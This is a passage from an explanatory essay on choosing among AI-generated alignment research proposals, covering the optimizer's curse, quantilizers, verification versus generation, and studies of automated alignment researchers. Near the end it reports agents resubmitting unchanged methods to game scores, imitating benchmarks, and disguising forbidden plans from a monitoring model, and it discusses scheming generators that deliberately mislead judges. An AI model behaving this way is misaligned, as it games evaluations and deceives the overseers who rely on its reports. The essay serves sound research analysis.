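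For a laboratory, the base distribution is whatever the generator usually writes. If errors are normally distributed and independent of true value, the average proposal in the top ten of 100 is only 69% as far above the pool average as the top-rated one, in both rating and true value. Compared with choosing the top-rated proposal, the rule therefore reduces both the laboratory's gain and the overstatement by 31%.

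The rule helps when errors have heavy tails. In the earlier example with such errors, the top-rated of 1,000 proposals was worth about a third of a standard deviation more than average, and the top-rated of 10,000 about half of that. A random proposal from the top tenth of either pool is worth about 0.9 standard deviations more than average, because most of the top tenth has only moderately high ratings. The rule helps less when the judge overrates a feature that tends to come with low value. In the example where the top-rated of 100 proposals was 0.26 worse than average, a random draw from the top ten would be 0.18 worse than average.

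MIRI also notes that the result depends strongly on the base distribution, and that quantilizers do badly in repeated games and when ordinary actions tend to have very high or very low expected utility. A generator tuned to please the judge is a bad base distribution, because even its typical proposals have the features that the judge overrates. Duplicates matter too, because an idea that appears ten times is ten times as likely to be drawn.

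Other methods weaken the selection by an adjustable amount. *Soft Best-of-n Sampling for Model Alignment* (2025) makes higher-rated replies more likely to be chosen, with a temperature setting that ranges from choosing a reply at random to always picking the top-rated one. *Inference-Time Reward Hacking in Large Language Models* (2025) tested this method on an artificial problem with a known true reward and up to 80 candidates. With a suitable temperature, it reduced the winner's curse and still achieved a competitive true reward. But finding that temperature requires some knowledge of true values, which for research proposals means having carried some of them out.

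The case for these rules also depends on how much harm a bad choice can do. Taylor's limit is most valuable when hidden losses could be enormous. A failed research proposal usually wastes only its budget, and when losses are capped like that, choosing the proposal with the best forecast is the better policy. Dangerous experiments could do far more harm, but a random draw from the top tenth of the list is a weak safeguard against that, and a laboratory would do better to review their risks separately.

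## Alignment research proposals, where the outcome may never be known

A laboratory can calibrate its judge by carrying out a random sample of proposals, but only if someone can later tell which ones worked. This is often impossible in *alignment* research, which tries to make AI systems do what people intend, because, as Baig and colleagues note, much of the work concerns the risks of future systems.

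### What today's experiments can settle

Suppose a proposal offers a new test for *scheming*, in which a model secretly pursues a goal. Within weeks, a laboratory can find out whether the test catches today's models that researchers have trained to scheme. Experiments on today's models can't show whether it would also catch a far more capable model that had learned to hide its goal by itself. If the test later finds nothing in such a model, either the model isn't scheming or the test missed it. Carrying out a random sample of proposals would show how well the judge predicts results on today's models, but not whether those results carry over to later ones.

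A reliable judge and an unreliable one can produce the same spread of ratings, so without outcomes the laboratory can't tell from the ratings alone how much they overstate the value of the proposals it chose.

The goal is often vague as well. *Automated alignment is harder than you think* (Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues, 2026), by four researchers at the UK's AI Security Institute, calls a task *fuzzy* if it has no clear criteria for success, and *hard to supervise* if human judgement of it is systematically flawed. Recognising a bus in a photograph is fuzzy but easy to supervise. Deciding how much an experiment on a small model reveals about a much larger one is both fuzzy and hard to supervise, and the value of many alignment proposals depends on that decision.

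### Alignment work with a measurable target

Some alignment problems already have benchmarks. In *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures*, Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026) had agents built on Claude Opus 4.8 work on ten such problems, including deception, sycophancy (agreeing with a user's mistaken belief) and jailbreaks (prompts that trick a model into helping with something harmful). The agents tried to fix each problem in a small open model with 2 to 7 billion parameters.

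Five agents worked in parallel on each problem for up to 48 hours. An agent read earlier results, proposed a training method and wrote a short paper about it before seeing any score. Once a monitoring model had approved the code, the agent trained the target model for about 30 minutes on one GPU. A separate program then scored the trained model on three to five safety benchmarks, using the share of the possible improvement it had achieved on each:

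share of the gap closed = (score − untrained model's score) / (1 − untrained model's score)

The agents tried to raise the geometric mean of these shares, which is zero if any benchmark fails to improve. They never saw the test questions, and the program disqualified methods that clearly damaged general ability.

The best method for deception closed 82% of the gap. It trained the model on pairs of prompts that differed only in whether a planted statement was true, so the model learned to correct false statements without contradicting everything. Chen and colleagues note that the winning scores are biased upwards because each is the best of roughly 150. The bias is probably modest. If 150 equally good methods were each tested on three 200-question benchmarks, and the untrained model scored 50%, the top score would be about 6 points too high.

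Chen and colleagues also ran checks outside the benchmarks that the agents were optimising. One was Petri, in which one model talks to the trained model and tries to provoke bad behaviour, and another model scores the result. They used Claude Sonnet 4.6 for both roles.

| Check | Did it influence the choice of method? | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Hidden benchmark, top-scoring method | No | Better than the untrained model on all ten problems |
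| Petri conversations, selected method | No | Better on almost every problem and conversation length |
| Hidden benchmark on a model 1.8 to 4.7 times larger, selected method | Partly | Gain preserved |

The last answer is "partly" because Chen and colleagues chose the method for the later tests by its score on the same hidden benchmark with the small model. These checks are good evidence that the gains are real, but an untrained model is a weak baseline. Petri also relies on a Claude model to judge bad behaviour, and a Claude model designed the methods, so the judge and the designer may share blind spots. In *Alignment is not solved*, Jan Leike, who has led alignment research at OpenAI and Anthropic, calls automated audits of this kind "very imperfect" but the best alignment metric so far.

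Chen and colleagues also paid 28 researchers with experience in AI safety to propose 30 methods for seven of the problems, spending up to eight hours on each. The agents' best method beat the best human idea on all seven, after 6.4 hours on average. But the researchers had about four ideas per problem and no chance to revise them. Even if the agents' methods were no better on average, the best of 150 scores would exceed the best of four by about 1.6 standard deviations. Chen and colleagues therefore don't treat this as a direct comparison.

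In another trial, Claude Sonnet 5 worked on an early version of Claude Opus 4.8 that had not had most of its alignment training. It tried more than 50 sets of training data in about 60 hours, and the best one produced a model with a Petri score of 65%, compared with 72% for the released model. Sonnet 5 was optimising the Petri score itself, so Petri was no longer an independent check and the 65% is probably somewhat too high.

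The study first appeared on Anthropic's blog as *Automated Researchers Can Reliably Mitigate Alignment Failures*. The later title describes the results better because it drops "reliably" and adds "well-characterized". The agents could choose among 150 methods because each took half an hour to test against a fixed target. Leike wrote on X that most alignment research is "not very crisp" and takes research taste to evaluate.

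### Whether judging is easier than producing

For research without such a target, much depends on whether people can judge work they could not have produced. In *A minimal viable product for alignment* (2022), Leike proposed building a system that helps find better alignment techniques, instead of trying to solve alignment once and for all. The plan relies on work being easier to evaluate than to produce. In the talk *Supervising AI on Hard Tasks*, he claimed this is true of academic research, including alignment research.

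The intuition is familiar from computer science, where checking a solution to an equation is usually easier than finding one. The alignment researcher John Wentworth argues in *Verification Is Not Easier Than Generation In General* that this intuition comes from problems in NP, a class defined by how easy the solutions are to check. For other problems, checking can be harder than generating. Anyone can write a program that eventually stops, but no general method can decide whether an arbitrary program will stop. At Leike's talk, an audience member pointed out that signing your name is easier than telling whether a scribble is your signature.

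Commenting on Leike's 2022 post, Wentworth objected that optimising for proposals that look good to a reviewer also rewards proposals that fool the reviewer. Paul Christiano, who founded the Alignment Research Center, replied that this depends on the field. He said that recognising good work is far easier than producing it in mathematics and physics, and he placed alignment somewhere in the middle. Leike thought it unlikely that people could reject every bad proposal, but he was fairly optimistic that people with AI assistance are better at evaluating proposals than at generating them.

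A laboratory with thousands of proposals needs something close to the strong claim to be true. In the earlier pool of 5,000 ideas, the judge accepted about 19 of the 21 good ones and about 500 of the 4,979 bad ones. For half of the accepted ideas to be good, it could accept only 19 bad ones, or about one in 260. The researchers who judged plans for SoundnessBench accepted about one in 12 of the unsound ones. Judging might well be ten times easier than writing and still not be accurate enough to choose among thousands of proposals.

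Leike notes that rejecting good proposals matters less than accepting bad ones, because a generator can write more good ones. But a pool ten times larger would give the same judge ten times as many bad proposals as well as ten times as many good ones.

### How much choosing can distort

A commenter on Leike's post estimated how many proposals could fool a reviewer. Of all possible texts of a certain length, perhaps 2²⁰⁰ look like promising alignment proposals and 2¹⁰⁰ are correct. A random promising text would then almost certainly be wrong, and selecting harder for texts that look promising would not help. Christiano answered that the same argument would imply that human researchers' proposals are almost certainly wrong, since they are also a tiny sample of the persuasive ones. Wentworth replied that people can trust their own thought process as well as its output, and an AI's process may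 be very different.

By this argument, the risk depends heavily on what the generator usually writes. Choosing one proposal from 1,000 can make any kind of proposal at most 1,000 times as common among the winners as in the generator's output. If the generator makes a certain persuasive mistake once in a million proposals, that mistake wins at most one time in 1,000. Training the generator on the judge's approval has no such limit and can make a rare mistake common. Choosing from a large pool is therefore less dangerous than training the generator with the same judge, as Yang and Shi's results also suggest. Another commenter recommended training a model to imitate existing alignment research, which avoids rewarding it for impressing reviewers.

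### Choosing the checkable proposals first

In *Can we safely automate alignment research?* (2025), the philosopher Joe Carlsmith divides alignment research by how people can evaluate it. He is most optimistic about work people can check through experiments or formal methods, and he calls the rest conceptual. He proposes automating the checkable work first and using it to improve how conceptual work is evaluated.

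This would also prevent a serious mistake in a pool that mixes conceptual and experimental proposals. If a judge makes much larger errors on the conceptual ones, the top-rated proposal would usually be conceptual even when an experimental one is better, as happened with the speculative charities in titotal's simulation.

Shrinkage corrects this, but it would then direct almost all the money to experiments. If the most important questions are conceptual, the laboratory would be neglecting them because they are hard to judge. A commenter on Carlsmith's essay fears a similar imbalance between alignment and work that makes AI more capable. Revenue eventually shows whether a system is more capable, while judging alignment depends on fallible humans. Carlsmith's order of work solves this problem only if the early experiments make conceptual proposals easier to judge and there is enough time. Some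 forecasters expect most alignment work to happen within a critical period of 6 to 12 months. *Intelligence Is Not the Bottleneck*, a position paper for the ICML 2026 conference, disputes this forecast's assumption that smarter AI would speed up alignment research as fast as the risks grow.

Carlsmith also distinguishes evaluating an output from evaluating the process that produced it. To evaluate the process, researchers could, for example, study how a model's behaviour generalises from easy tasks to hard ones, or look for signs of scheming inside it. A laboratory could use this evidence to estimate the group average, and perhaps the spread, in the shrinkage formula, but not to identify the best of a thousand proposals by the same model.

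### Errors that nobody intends

Bowkis and colleagues are less optimistic. They ask what could go wrong if a developer uses AI agents to show that the next model is safe, and they assume the agents are not scheming. They worry most about research that looks convincing but contains errors nobody notices. Training on human approval removes only the mistakes that reviewers catch. Agents may also make mistakes that no person would, such as saving a test for scheming in a file called scheming_test.py, which reveals its purpose to the model under test.

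Choosing from a pool concentrates such errors even if the generator was not trained on approval and nobody tried to deceive the judge. Suppose one proposal in 20 has a flaw that the judge misses and that makes it look 2 points better than it is. With s and e both 1, the top-rated of 100 proposals has the flaw 54% of the time. Reviewers who sampled the pool at random would rarely come across it.

Judging each proposal accurately is not enough either, because a safety assessment combines many results. Bowkis and colleagues describe ten papers that each give evidence that a model isn't scheming, but all rely on the same theory of how models behave. Suppose there is a 50% chance of scheming before seeing the papers, and each paper's result is three times as likely if the model isn't scheming. If the papers are independent, the chance of scheming drops to about one in 59,000. But if there is a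 10% chance that the shared theory is wrong, and a scheming model would then produce the same reassuring results, the chance drops only to about one in 11. A laboratory that funds the ten top-rated proposals one by one could easily end up with such a set, which is another reason to choose from several groups.

Bowkis and colleagues argue that alignment can't rely on later work to expose mistakes, as most sciences can, because an overoptimistic assessment could lead a developer to deploy a dangerous model before anyone finds the error. They see two ways to train agents that perform well the first time, both with open problems. One is to train them on easier tasks and hope that the skill carries over. The other is *scalable oversight*, which splits a hard judgement into parts that people can check. Some of those parts would still need difficult judgements, and existing methods don't have a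 good way to recombine correlated evidence.

They also suggest testing agents on research projects that finished after the model's training data ends. Because the outcomes of these projects are known, a laboratory could use them to measure its judge's reliability. That would replace a guess about r with a measurement from related work, but the judge could still do worse on questions about future systems.

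### A precise theory as the target

Wentworth thinks the difficulty is in the specification. In *Why Not Just Outsource Alignment Research To An AI?* (2023), he compares the laboratory to a client who hires an expert without understanding the job, and expects the client's ignorance to be the main obstacle. In the discussion of Leike's post, he argued that evaluation is easy in mathematics, physics and computer science because those fields have robust definitions of what they study. He calls these "True Names". Alignment does not yet have such definitions for ideas such as goals and agents, and he wants theorists to find them.

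The Alignment Research Center (ARC) has a precise target for part of its research. It treats how often a model will cause a catastrophe as an estimation problem, and it looks for ways to estimate a quantity from a model's structure at least as accurately as random sampling does. Researchers can check a proposed estimator by comparing its accuracy with that of sampling, so hundreds of automated researchers could work on this without anyone having to judge which ideas sound promising.

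A precise target could improve the choice a great deal. In the earlier example, a judge with an e of 3 picked one of 1,000 proposals that was worth 1.0 more than average and rated it 9.2 too high. Suppose a theory removes all the random error but measures something slightly different from what the laboratory wants, and the difference is unrelated to true value and has a standard deviation of 1 across proposals. The pick is then worth 2.3 more than average, and its score is 2.3 too high. This error is smaller, but a new test would repeat it exactly because it would use the same definition.

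The general-ability check in the study by Chen and colleagues disqualified a method only if performance fell by more than the test's uncertainty. The tests were small, so this allowed drops of roughly 11 to 13 points. The winning methods lowered instruction-following scores on all ten problems, by 9.5 to 12 points on five of them. Safety training may lower these scores anyway, so the drops don't prove that the search exploited the check. But the agents had nothing to gain from avoiding damage that the check allowed.

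The definition itself can be wrong without its users noticing. A commenter on the paper by Bowkis and colleagues gives the example of autopilots that flew aircraft into the ground while following their specification exactly. Researchers from outside engineering had to introduce the idea that pilots could be confused about which mode the autopilot was in. A commenter on Leike's post doubted that formal definitions would help much, since only an informal argument can show that a definition matches what people care about. Christiano replied that recognising a good definition, or a good argument against one, is still easier than inventing it. If he is right, a laboratory should put much more effort into checking the definition than into ranking the proposals that satisfy it. ARC also wants its estimators to withstand an adversary. They would need to, because ARC plans to train a model until the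 estimated risk is low.

### Generators that mislead on purpose

The optimizer's curse can arise without any intent to deceive. A model trying to get its developers to accept a bad proposal would pose a different problem, because it could give every proposal a flaw where the judge doesn't look. Selection can make a flaw at most 1,000 times more common, but that limit would then give no protection because the flaw would already be common in the generator's output.

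Chen and colleagues found some behaviour between these extremes, flagging 39 of the 1,601 methods (2.4%) for cheating. In 26 cases, the agent resubmitted an unchanged method in the hope of a luckier score, deliberately exploiting the optimizer's curse. One agent described this as "just a lottery on a fixed-quality model". In ten cases, agents built training data that imitated a benchmark, and in eight they tried to disguise a forbidden plan from the reviewing model. Some cases involved more than one of these tactics. Only the repeated submissions succeeded, with one reaching the top three on its leaderboard. These counts exclude any cheating the monitor missed, and Chen and colleagues note that their agents were not trying hard to avoid detection.

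When outcomes can be measured, carrying out a random sample of the proposals can show that the judge overrates the whole pool, but not whether the generator intended this. A held-out test is effective against a deceptive generator only if the generator can't find or recognise it. Chen and colleagues therefore had the operating system block access to the hidden benchmark instead of trusting the agents not to look.

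Eliezer Yudkowsky, who co-founded the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, believes that any AI smart enough to help with alignment will also be smart enough to be trying to kill people, according to Christiano's comment on Leike's post. Christiano found this unpersuasive and poorly explained, though he thought there was roughly an even chance that AI would be better than people at advancing AI before it had made enough progress on alignment. If Yudkowsky is right, such a model would deliberately try to mislead its judge, and a laboratory could not rely on any ranking of its proposals, however well it had measured the judge's errors on proposals from honest models.
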